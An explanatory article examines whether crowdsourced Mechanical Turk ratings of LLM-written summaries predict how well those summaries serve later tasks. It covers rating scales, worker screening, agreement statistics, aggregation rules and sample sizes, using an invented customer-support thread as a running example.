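# Do crowdsourced ratings of LLM summaries predict how well the summaries work in later tasks?

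## What a rating measures and what a downstream test measures

Large language models now summarize news stories, medical visits, meetings and email threads. To find out how good the summaries are, developers often use crowdsourcing, paying workers on an online marketplace to read each summary and score it, usually from 1 to 5. These scores are fairly cheap and quick to collect, and with a few thousand of them a developer can report that one model's summaries average 4.3 and another's 3.9.

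A summary is often just an input to another task. A doctor may read it in place of the full record, or a program may pass it to a second model. The summary's rating is then useful only to the extent that it predicts whether the doctor or the second model does the task correctly.

### One thread, two measurements

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop's support desk about a leaking espresso machine, and the exchange runs to 40 messages over three weeks. The customer first asks for a replacement, and the shop sends one, but the courier loses it. In message 23, an agent promises to refund the shipping fee. In message 31, the customer asks for a refund for the machine instead of another replacement, and wants it sent to a new card because the old one has expired. Most of the other messages are apologies, tracking numbers, photographs of the leak and a digression about descaling.

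The shop has automated its replies. One model condenses the 40 messages into about 120 words. A second model receives the summary but not the thread and writes the next reply to the customer.

The shop could check this arrangement by showing the thread and the summary to several workers, asking each for a score from 1 to 5, and averaging the scores. Or it could check the reply instead. A supervisor who knows the case would list ten points the reply has to get right (a refund rather than a replacement, the new card, the shipping fee and so on) and count how many it does.

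Suppose the first model produces two candidate summaries. Summary A reads smoothly and covers nearly everything, but it leaves out message 31. Workers rate it 4.6. The second model therefore lacks the information that the customer wants a refund, so it offers another replacement, and its reply scores 6 out of 10. Summary B describes the lost parcel twice and is rated only 4.2, but it includes message 31, and the resulting reply scores 9. Neither measurement is a mistake. The workers judged that A covers more of the thread, and they may be right, but they weren't asked how well the second model could reply using it.

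Researchers call the workers' scores an intrinsic evaluation and the supervisor's count an extrinsic one. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, take the distinction from Mani (2001). An intrinsic evaluation tests the summarizer itself, while an extrinsic evaluation tests how its summaries affect the completion of another task. This downstream task is one that someone or something does using the summary in place of its source. Downstream performance is the measured result on that task, here the supervisor's count out of ten.

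A downstream test can measure accuracy, time or effort. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2024) treat a summary as useful if it helps people finish a task, and they measure how long people take and how often they are right. Their tasks are answering questions about an article, choosing topic labels for it, and judging how similar two articles are. A test could also measure how much effort an editor needs to make a summary acceptable. A worker's opinion that a summary looks useful is still a rating, because the worker has not done the task.

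In those tasks, the summary has a human reader, the person who uses it. In the support thread example, it has a model reader, the second model. That example is also a generative pipeline, in which one model produces text or images from another model's summary. A human reader who finds a gap in the summary can sometimes open the original thread, but a model reader that receives only the summary cannot. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes this hazard in systems that look up documents and write answers from them, where anything the summary omits or distorts is passed on without warning to the stage that writes the answer.

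Downstream performance is hard to predict because it depends on the summary, the reader and the task together, while a rating depends on the summary and the people who rated it. If summary A went to a more cautious model, one that asks the customer to confirm before it ships anything, the reply might score 8. If the task were sorting threads by product instead of writing a reply, the missing message 31 would not matter.

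People still use ratings mainly because downstream tests take more resources. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) gives this as the reason intrinsic methods are more popular than extrinsic ones. In the support thread example, somebody who knows the case has to write ten points for every thread, run the second model, and mark every reply. If the shop later replaces the second model, it has to do much of that again.

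### Informativeness, conciseness and fluency

Workers rarely give a single overall score. More often they rate several qualities separately, and three of these come up again and again.

Raters judge a summary's informativeness (how much of the source's important content it carries), conciseness (how free it is of repetition and unneeded detail) and fluency (how grammatical and easy to read it is). Summary B, which tells the reader about the parcel twice, should lose points for conciseness but keep most of its points for informativeness. Fluency is the only one of the three that a worker can rate without opening the thread. To judge properly whether 120 words hold the important content of 40 messages, a worker needs to know what the messages said, or at least have a trustworthy stand-in for them.

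Papers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which draws on many rating datasets, defines informativeness as how far a summary covers the main points of its source, which is close to the definition above. *ACM* (2022), a paper on summarizing several documents at once, defines it as the number of unique facts in the summary, so a summary could score well by listing every tracking number. *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (2023) asks workers which summary gives useful information consistent with a human-written summary, rather than with the source.

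Fluency is, if anything, less well defined. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that machine translation researchers almost never properly defined the word for their annotators and relied on intuition instead. It also cites a published definition that requires fluent sentences to be non-repetitive, which makes fluency overlap with conciseness. Two papers that report "fluency" may therefore have measured somewhat different things. Dai and colleagues make the same complaint about rating terms generally, and think the problem makes comparison with earlier work difficult and unreliable.

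### What a correlation looks like

Testing whether ratings predict downstream performance requires both measurements on the same summaries and a way to express how closely they agree. Nearly everyone uses a correlation coefficient, which is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when summaries with higher ratings tend to lead to better replies, negative when they tend to lead to worse ones, and near zero when ratings don't help predict reply quality, at least for trends that run in one direction.

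Three coefficients are commonly used. To see how they differ, suppose the shop has five summaries of the support thread, including A and B.

| Summary | Average informativeness rating | Points right in the reply, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 6 |
| B | 4.2 | 9 |
| C | 3.8 | 8 |
| D | 3.4 | 4 |
| E | 3.0 | 5 |

Pearson's coefficient, r, uses the actual sizes of the scores. It measures how close the summaries would lie to a straight line if their ratings were plotted against their reply scores. The calculation starts with how far each summary's rating is above or below the average rating, divided by the ratings' standard deviation (their typical spread). It does the same for the reply scores, then multiplies each summary's two results. The average of these products over all the summaries is r, which is 0.53 here.

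Spearman's coefficient, ρ, depends only on the ranks of the scores, not their sizes. For example, A is first by rating and third by reply, and B is second by rating and first by reply. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. The squared gaps add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, is based on comparing the summaries in pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs. In seven of them, the summary with the higher rating also gives the better reply; in the other three (A and B, A and C, D and E), it gives the worse one. Kendall's τ is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of pairs, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

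The same five summaries yield 0.53, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the formula, though five is far too few to conclude anything from. The rank-based coefficients have some appeal for ratings because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much to a worker as the step from 4 to 5. The choice of coefficient matters when comparing papers, because Kendall's τ is usually well below the other two.

For bell-shaped data, it is easy to calculate how far Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ fall below Pearson's r. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) collects the formulas. In large samples ρ approaches (6/π)·arcsin(r/2), and the expected value of τ is (2/π)·arcsin(r). The table below applies these formulas and adds two plainer ways to read the same correlations. The first is the chance that two randomly chosen cases rank in the same order on both measures (Liu, Carlson and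 Kelley, 2019, *Common language effect size for correlations*). The second is the share of cases in the top third on one measure that are also in the top third on the other (Mõttus, 2022, *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*).

| Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order on both measures | Top third by rating that is also top third by reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
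| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% | 72% |

If ratings and downstream performance have a correlation of 0.2, choosing the higher-rated of two summaries is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A scatter plot would show a round cloud with no obvious tilt. At 0.5 the tilt is visible, but the choice is still wrong one time in three. Cohen's rule of thumb, common in psychology, counts 0.5 as a "large" correlation, and that error rate is a reason not to rely on such labels. At 0.8 the points form a fairly narrow band, but the higher-rated summary is still the worse one in one pair out of five.

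These conversions are only approximate for real ratings, because scores on a five-point scale are not bell-shaped and produce many ties. The conversions are still good enough to give a rough sense of the numbers.

### Three questions in one

Whether ratings predict downstream performance can mean at least three things, depending on how the ratings will be used. Dai and colleagues distinguish three uses of automatic metrics, which are programs that score summaries without human raters: deciding which summarizer is better, choosing the best of several candidate summaries, and detecting problematic ones. The same division applies to human ratings with little change.

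The shop may be deciding which of two summarizers to buy. It runs both on 500 threads and compares their average ratings with their average reply scores. Ratings can guide this purchase well even if they are wrong about a great many single threads. Perhaps on 200 of the 500 the higher-rated summary led to the worse reply, but as long as such errors fall on both sides, they largely cancel in the averages. (Researchers speak of the system level when they compare summarizers' averages, and of the summary level when they compare individual summaries.)

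The shop may instead have already bought a summarizer, have it write two summaries of each thread, and want to pass on the better one. Averaging ratings over threads doesn't help here, because the shop is choosing between two summaries of a single thread. Even so, this choice isn't necessarily harder than choosing a summarizer. Suppose one of the summarizers on sale writes in neat short paragraphs that workers like, and this style raises every rating by half a point without improving any replies. A shop that compares average ratings could then buy the wrong summarizer. When it compares two summaries from that summarizer, both ratings include the extra half point, so the style doesn't affect the comparison, and the higher-rated summary may well be the better choice.

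The last use of ratings is to decide whether a summary is good enough to send to the second model or whether a person should read the thread. Ranking summaries correctly is not enough for this decision. If two summaries both leave out message 31, workers can correctly prefer the one that leads to the slightly less bad reply, but the customer is offered another espresso machine either way. A correlation coefficient cannot reveal this problem, because it stays the same when every reply score rises or falls by the same amount. A single cut-off also ignores differences between threads, since a summary rated 4 may be good enough for a forgotten password but not for a three-week dispute over a refund.

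A stricter cut-off doesn't make up for a weak correlation. Mõttus works through the arithmetic for employers who screen job applicants with a personality test, and the same arithmetic applies to summaries. Suppose one summary in four leads to an acceptable reply, and ratings correlate with reply quality at 0.25. If the shop keeps the top half of summaries by rating, about 31% of those lead to acceptable replies, and it keeps 63% of all the summaries that would. If it keeps only the top 5%, the share rises to about 43%, but the shop rejects more than nine in ten of the summaries that would have worked. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a bad reply does. A shop can tolerate many bad replies if an employee reads each one before it goes out, but probably not if it issues refunds automatically.

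## How workers on Mechanical Turk are asked to rate a summary

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was a common place to buy ratings of summaries. Amazon shut it down on September 30, 2026, and developers now use competitors such as Prolific. But some of the most detailed studies of crowd ratings were done on Mechanical Turk, and rating jobs on Prolific look much the same.

### Who may take the job

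On Mechanical Turk, a customer (a "requester") posted small tasks with a price on each, and workers picked from those open to them. In a summary-rating job, a task typically contained an article and a few summaries of it, and several workers did each task.

Three teams that collected crowdsourced judgments filtered workers by country, experience and approval rate. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 models wrote for 100 news articles. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) searched Mechanical Turk for workers who could rate summaries reliably. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had workers on Prolific compare answers of about 250 words based on retrieved documents. Writing such answers is similar to summarizing several sources at once.

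| Study | Workers' location | Past tasks | Approval rate | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | US, UK, Australia | at least 10,000 | at least 97% | about $12 |
| Zhang and colleagues | US | more than 1,000 | at least 99% | $2 for the entry test, then $7.50 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | countries with English as an official language | at least 500 | above 99% | $13.20 |

The approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted, and it is only a loose guide to care or skill. Krista Pawloski, who started on Mechanical Turk in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters could reject work and refuse to pay for it with no repercussions. The rate could therefore fall below 99% for a careful worker who had bad luck, or stay above it for a careless worker whose tasks nobody checked.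 Pawloski also cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on the site as a full-time job, which would give a worker good reason to work fast.

Zhang and colleagues added a qualification test. Workers first read definitions of six qualities, with good and bad examples, and wrote the instructions in their own words. They then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The last article came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

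All 200 workers who took the test had passed the filters in the table, but 62 failed the attention check. Only 26 made at most one mistake, and they could go on to ten longer tasks, each with four summaries to score from 1 to 10. Seven never started, seven quit partway, and 12 finished. Finding these 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each.

### What the worker sees, and how the scales are worded

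Fabbri and colleagues showed each worker an article and five summaries of it in random order. One of the five was always the reference summary that came with the article in the dataset, so that workers had a common point of comparison. The workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build into an organized whole), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency and relevance.

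None of these quite measures informativeness. Relevance comes closest, but workers were told that a summary "should include only important information from the source document" and that they should mark down redundancy and excess. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), which gives a language model much the same criteria, uses the phrase "all and only the important aspects". The scale therefore combines informativeness with conciseness. A summary of the espresso machine thread could get a 3 for leaving out the refund or for including six tracking numbers. The rating wouldn't show which, even though omitting the refund would ruin the reply and including the tracking numbers probably wouldn't matter.

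Other studies divide up content differently:

| Study | Name of the quality | What earns a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | Relevance | Only important content, without redundancy or excess |
| Zhang and colleagues | Saliency | The most important information, without the less important parts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coverage of the reference | Everything in the reference summary also appears in the candidate |
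| Gienapp and colleagues | Broad coverage | More aspects of the topic than the other answer |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Deep coverage | More detailed explanations than the other answer |

The tracking numbers would lower a summary's scores for relevance and saliency. They might raise its score for deep coverage, just as they would raise its count of unique facts in *ACM*. Dai and colleagues describe a protocol meant to be less subjective, in which raters judge small units of content one at a time instead of scoring the whole summary.

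*Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes every score on its rating scales, whereas many scales leave workers to decide what a 3 means. For fluency, a 1 means that the text is ungrammatical or very difficult to understand, a 3 that it is generally correct, and a 5 that it is easy to follow and has no errors. For conciseness, a 1 means that the summary repeats ideas several times, gives excessive detail or is verbose. A 5 means that "all ideas are described with appropriately complex or simple sentences", which doesn't cover length or repetition, so the two ends of the conciseness scale describe different qualities.

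Workers also have trouble rating each quality separately. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried the four *SummEval* criteria and found almost no agreement between annotators, who seemed unable to make such fine distinctions. The researchers kept only coherence and consistency. In *SummEval* itself, the spread of workers' scores was very similar for all four qualities, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that workers' overall impression of a summary influenced each score. An average fluency score may therefore partly measure how much workers liked the summary.

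### Rating without the source

Fang and colleagues summarized scientific papers that averaged about 6,000 words. These were too long and technical to give to raters, who saw only pairs of summaries. The researchers therefore dropped relevance and kept coherence, conciseness and fluency. (Their seven raters were authors of the paper and close associates, not crowd workers.)

Dropping the relevance rating was right, because raters need the source to spot omissions. Conciseness is also harder to rate without the source, though less so. Raters can see repetition in the summary itself, but whether a detail was worth including depends on the paper. Workers who couldn't see the espresso machine thread would notice the repetition in summary B but not the omission in summary A, however carefully they read.

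Workers can compare a summary with a reference summary instead of the full source. In one of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave workers a reference and four candidates, and asked how much of the information in each candidate appeared in the reference, and vice versa. This saves a lot of reading, but flaws in the reference then affect the ratings. The experts in *SummEval* gave the reference summaries an average of 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.14 for a baseline that just copies the first three sentences of the article. Some of the references contained links and teasers for other stories.

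### Which answers get thrown out

Workers who are shown the source may not read it. Zhang and colleagues recorded when workers opened each task, scrolled and entered scores. One of the 12 workers who had passed every test usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute.

Removing this worker raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Alpha measures how much raters agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

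Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire completed in under ten minutes and had other workers redo it. Each questionnaire had 15 pairs of answers, so a worker could pass by spending an average of 20 seconds on each text, enough time for a fast reader to get through about half of it. Workers who skimmed could therefore pass this check, although those who quickly clicked at random would not.

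Requiring workers to spend a minimum time on each task may not help much. Zhang and colleagues gave their reference task to 276 workers who had passed only the basic filters, and alpha was 0.080. Only 25 of these workers had spent long enough and done at least three tasks, and alpha hardly changed when the others were excluded.

Both teams also used MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. Gienapp and colleagues removed roughly the lowest quarter of workers, and average agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Zhang and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.38 by keeping 19% of workers and 0.75 by keeping 8%. However, keeping only 8% left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. Part of the improvement is automatic because MACE has no answer key, so it tends to give low competence estimates to workers who often disagree with the others. Removing those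 workers raises agreement whether or not they were right.

Screening workers in advance worked better. Eight of the 12 workers from the qualification test completed the same 30 tasks, with an alpha of 0.534. Researchers can also pay for answers they discard; Zhang and colleagues rejected nobody's work.

### Scores, pairs and best-worst choices

Workers who score a summary from 1 to 5 must each decide what deserves a 4, and their standards differ. In a pairwise comparison, a worker sees two summaries and picks the better one, so a strict rater and a generous one can give the same answer.

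Gienapp and colleagues tested both pairwise comparisons and separate ratings. For the comparisons, five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven questions, such as which answer "is easier to follow". For the separate ratings, five workers rated each of 47 answers on four-point scales, such as from "very basic" to "very detailed". After the same correction for competence, agreement was 0.41 for pairs and 0.21 for separate ratings. The second figure comes from a small sample, but the gap is large, and they cite several earlier studies that also found pairwise judgments more reliable.

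Workers comparing pairs also distinguished fairly well between the qualities. Their judgments of broad coverage and ease of following had a Kendall's τ of only 0.18, so the answer with broader coverage was not always judged easier to follow.

In about a fifth of the pairs, most of the seven questions produced no majority among the five workers. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and agreed no better than chance (alpha was 0.03), so the disagreement probably came from the two answers being too similar rather than from the workers. The researchers chose the neutral option more often than the workers, who tended to pick a side.

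The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of summaries, and ten summaries of one thread already make 45 pairs. Best-worst scaling reduces the number of judgments by showing the worker perhaps four summaries at once and asking which is best and which is worst. With four summaries, these two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. A summary's score is usually the share of times workers marked it best minus the share of times they marked it worst. However, keeping four summaries in mind at once is hard if they are long.

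A pairwise comparison helps a team choose the better of two summaries, but not decide whether either is good enough to use. Best-worst scaling has the same limitation. A score from 1 to 5 is meant to measure how good each summary is, even if workers disagree about what a 4 means.

### How closely workers match experts

Gillick and Liu (2010) warn in *Non-expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems Is Risky* that non-experts' judgments of summaries may differ greatly from experts'. Fabbri and colleagues cite this warning, and to check it they had five workers and three experts rate each summary under the same instructions. The experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarization.

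The workers agreed with one another moderately well, with an alpha of 0.49. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 in the second, but in that round they could see one another's scores and discuss disputed cases, so that figure isn't comparable with the workers'. More importantly, the correlation between the workers' and experts' average scores for each summary was close to zero.

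Fabbri and colleagues print a few examples of how this can happen. They chose these to illustrate the problem, so the gaps are not typical.

| Summary | Quality | Experts' average | Workers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear account of a palace guard's fall | Consistency | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Says the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | Consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Says it was caught on "camera camera camera" | Consistency | 5.0 | 3.2 |
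| The same summary | Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reference summary that tells readers to "click here" for more news | Relevance | 2.3 | 4.4 |

The experts treated "camera camera camera" only as a fluency problem. The workers also took points off for consistency, although the statement is true. They took far fewer points off for the manhole cover, which is a factual error that a second model could pass on to a customer.

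Stricter screening does not clearly fix this. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 questions from their reference task and compared their screened workers' median answers with those of experts. Spearman's ρ was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, too wide to show whether the two groups agreed. GPT-4, given nearly the same instructions, reached 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

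Some of the workers' ratings are hard to defend. One candidate summary, about two red panda cubs, was identical to its reference except that it said "in" the Isle of Man instead of "on". The experts gave it 5 for how much of the reference appeared in the candidate, and the workers gave it 2. Another reference was about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the candidate read, in full, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The experts gave it 1 for how much of the candidate appeared in the reference, and the workers gave it 5. These workers had passed an attention check, got at most one answer wrong on a qualification test and agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did, so high agreement evidently doesn't show that the answers are right.

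Dai and colleagues mention a Mechanical Turk study in which the majority verdict of three workers agreed almost perfectly with one expert's. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86. The comparison covered only 20 summaries, and the workers chose between categories, which probably leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale.

Experts' ratings don't measure downstream performance directly, so workers could in principle disagree with experts and predict it better. But if the two groups' ratings are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with reply quality can't add up to more than 1. If experts' ratings correlated with reply quality at 0.8, for example, workers' ratings could reach at most 0.6. A near-zero correlation between the groups, like the one in *SummEval*, therefore means that at least one group's ratings correlate with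 reply quality at no more than about 0.7, but it doesn't show which group's.

### Workers who use language models

A worker paid by the task earns more per hour by letting a chatbot do it. Gienapp and colleagues guarded against this in a separate part of their study, where they hired 34 people on the freelance site Upwork to write answers. They banned language models, saved each draft every 300 milliseconds, and logged clicks, key presses and pasting. Reviewers then watched a sped-up replay of every answer, looking for pasted text, sudden jumps in length, perfectly even typing and an absence of corrected typos.

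The study ended with 903 human-written answers, and 86 had to be redone because the writer failed either the spam check or the screening for writing tools. Some of those 86 may not have involved a language model. But the researchers had hand-picked these writers after a paid trial and told them about the checks, so an ordinary crowd might well do worse.

Cheating is harder to detect on a rating task than on one that involves typing, because the worker only clicks on a number and leaves no keystrokes to replay. Having a model do the rating is also cheap. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* puts the cost of rating all 1,600 *SummEval* summaries at $3.20, and estimates that human raters cost 10 to 20 times as much.

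Going by the 50 questions above, a worker who secretly passed the task to GPT-4 might have matched the experts better than one who did it honestly. But a developer who pays five workers wants five separate opinions. If all five consult the same model, the developer gets roughly one opinion repeated five times, and their high agreement looks like a sign of quality. Competence filters such as MACE could make this worse by keeping workers who used the model and discarding one who read the thread.

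## How ratings are sampled and averaged into a score

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tests a new way for a language model to choose its next word and reports an average rating of 4.32 out of 5 for the resulting news summaries. That average is based on about 2,000 ratings. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated summaries of 200 articles for fluency and relevance. The researchers discarded responses that failed an attention check, took the median (middle) score for each summary's fluency and relevance, and then averaged all the medians.

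Another team could have got a different score for the same method by picking different articles, hiring ten workers or using the mean. The eight other settings in the test and the human-written summaries all scored between 4.25 and 4.35, so small choices like these could easily change the ranking.

### Which summaries workers rate

Researchers can't have people rate everything a summarizer produces, so they take a sample, often a random one. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries published from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 51 used fewer than 35 documents, and only 18 used 100 or more. Two to five people usually judged each summary. In 58 of the studies, the researchers didn't report how many people took part overall. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, likewise found that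 few papers describe their participants and procedure.

A small sample can miss rare failures. If 5% of a summarizer's outputs leave out something vital, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of those outputs. For a sample of 100, the chance is below 1%.

Random samples are also somewhat wasteful for comparing summarizers, because an article that every model summarizes equally well doesn't help show which model is better. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) instead picked items on which, for example, the models' outputs differed most. With about 70% of the data, they got the same result as with the full test set. But the chosen articles are no longer typical, so their average rating is a poor guide to how good the summaries will be in ordinary use.

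### From several ratings to one score

Suppose five workers each rate two more summaries of the espresso machine thread:

| Summary | Ratings | Mean | Median | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |

The workers agree that F is middling but are split on G, perhaps because three liked how it reads and two noticed that it never mentions the refund. Both summaries have the same mean rating. Taking the median or the majority vote gives G a perfect score, because it discards the ratings of the two workers who may have found the problem.

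The median can be less affected by a careless rating. If a worker had misclicked and given F a 1 instead of a 3, the mean would drop to 3.0 but the median would stay at 3. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a lone low score came from a careless worker or an observant one. Publishing the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for F and 2.0 for G, would at least show that workers disagreed more about G.

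Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, compared several rules for combining real ratings into a score. They tried the mean, the majority vote, MACE and CrowdTruth, another method that allows for disagreement among workers. 24 screened workers rated each of 50 short summaries of posts from Deutsche Telekom's customer forum. The expert score was the average from two master's students in linguistics, who rated the same summaries and met to discuss their disagreements. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the crowd's and the experts' scores for four of the nine questions.

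| Quality | Mean | Majority vote | CrowdTruth | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The mean beat the majority vote on all nine questions, but the differences between the rules were not statistically significant with only 50 summaries. Iskender and colleagues recommend the mean, partly because it is the easiest to apply.

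They call three of their nine questions "extrinsic": how useful the summary is for the forum user's query, how useful the original posts are, and how much of the posts' information the summary preserves. *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2021) uses the same label for the same ratings. The label is misleading because workers only gave opinions on a five-point scale. Nobody used a summary to complete a task, such as repairing a phone connection or cancelling a contract. The correlation of 0.69 between workers' and experts' usefulness ratings therefore measures only how well their opinions agree.

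### Averaging over a whole system

If five of the shop's 100 summaries omit the refund, and workers notice every omission and rate those summaries 1 instead of 4.5, the summarizer's average falls by less than 0.2. A slightly clumsy style in all 100 summaries could lower the average just as much, even though it wouldn't cause any customer to get the wrong reply.

A developer who sees only an average rating may think a typical summary has a small error or two when many are unusable. Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem (2026), in *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text*, analyzed expert ratings of 1,562 illustrated news summaries from nine models. The average for consistency was 4.04, but the ratings were concentrated at the two ends of the scale. The top bin had 937 summaries and the lowest had 225, about one in seven, while the two bins just above the lowest had only 110 between them. The summaries in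 the lowest bin averaged 1.79 for overall quality.

Ali and colleagues also ran a crowd evaluation, in which three Mechanical Turk workers rated summaries for each of 200 articles. The averages were 3.90 for the text, 4.04 for the relevance of the images, 3.89 for their diversity and 4.00 overall. The summaries may really have been about equally good in every respect, or workers may tend to click 4 when nothing looks wrong. Looking at whether the workers gave high scores to the same summaries helps distinguish these explanations.

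### Agreement and reliability

For text quality, workers gave the same score 49% of the time and came within one point of each other 90% of the time. However, 80% of the scores were 4 or 5, so many matches would happen by chance. The published mean, standard deviation and share of high scores can be used to estimate how often workers gave each score. Two people picking scores at random in those proportions would match about 48% of the time. For image relevance, the estimated chance agreement is 35%, compared with an actual 44%. These comparisons assume that the agreement figures refer to pairs of workers.

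Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is about 0 for the text and 0.14 for image relevance. Krippendorff's alpha can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ali and colleagues consider their ratings consistent enough for aggregate analysis. With 600 ratings, the average of 3.90 is fairly precise, but the ratings contain little information about which texts were better than others.

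Kappa and alpha measure agreement between individual workers' ratings, but a results table contains averages of those ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between summaries rather than noise.

It is possible to calculate how much averaging helps. Suppose single ratings have a variance of 1, of which r is real and 1 − r is noise. Averaging k workers' ratings leaves the real part as it was. If the workers' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the noise shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The real share of the total is then r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

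reliability of the average = k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.30, three workers give 0.90/1.60 = 0.56, and ten give 3.00/3.70 = 0.81.

| Workers per summary | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

The second and third workers together add 0.26 to the reliability, while the eleventh to twentieth together add only 0.09. Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on Mechanical Turk by twice collecting 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. One worker's ratings had a reliability of 0.574, and the average of 13 had a reliability of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

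Iskender and colleagues also found that agreement with experts leveled off as they added workers. Three workers were too few to match the experts well, but after five to eight, depending on the question (seven for informativeness), another worker was no longer worth the cost. Agreement was generally better when the posts were short and easy to read, so harder sources might need more workers or different ones.

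If all the workers make the same mistake, perhaps because they all skim, averaging doesn't remove it and the formula counts it as signal. Something similar may have happened in *SummEval*. Narayanan (2026) calculated in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that a single crowd rating there had a reliability of just under 0.5, and the average of five had about 0.83. Noise therefore can't explain why the crowd's scores were almost unrelated to the experts'.

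Narayanan then checked what the crowd's scores depended on. Differences between the 16 models explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts' scores. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, so workers were partly reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Most of what the workers agreed on remains unexplained. A developer could not have used these ratings to choose a summarizer, and hiring another 20 such workers would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

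### More workers or more summaries

A developer who can afford 300 ratings could buy one rating each for 300 summaries, or 30 ratings each for ten. The second plan gives a very good estimate of how workers rate those ten summaries. But another ten might be much better or worse, and adding more workers per summary doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

With n summaries and k workers on each, the standard error of a summarizer's average (its typical distance from the value that unlimited ratings would give) is √((r + (1 − r)/k)/n), if single ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The number of workers shrinks only the noise, while the number of summaries shrinks everything. For r = 0.30, the same 300 ratings give:

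| Summaries | Workers per summary | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.18 |

Even an unlimited number of workers would only bring the last figure down to 0.17.

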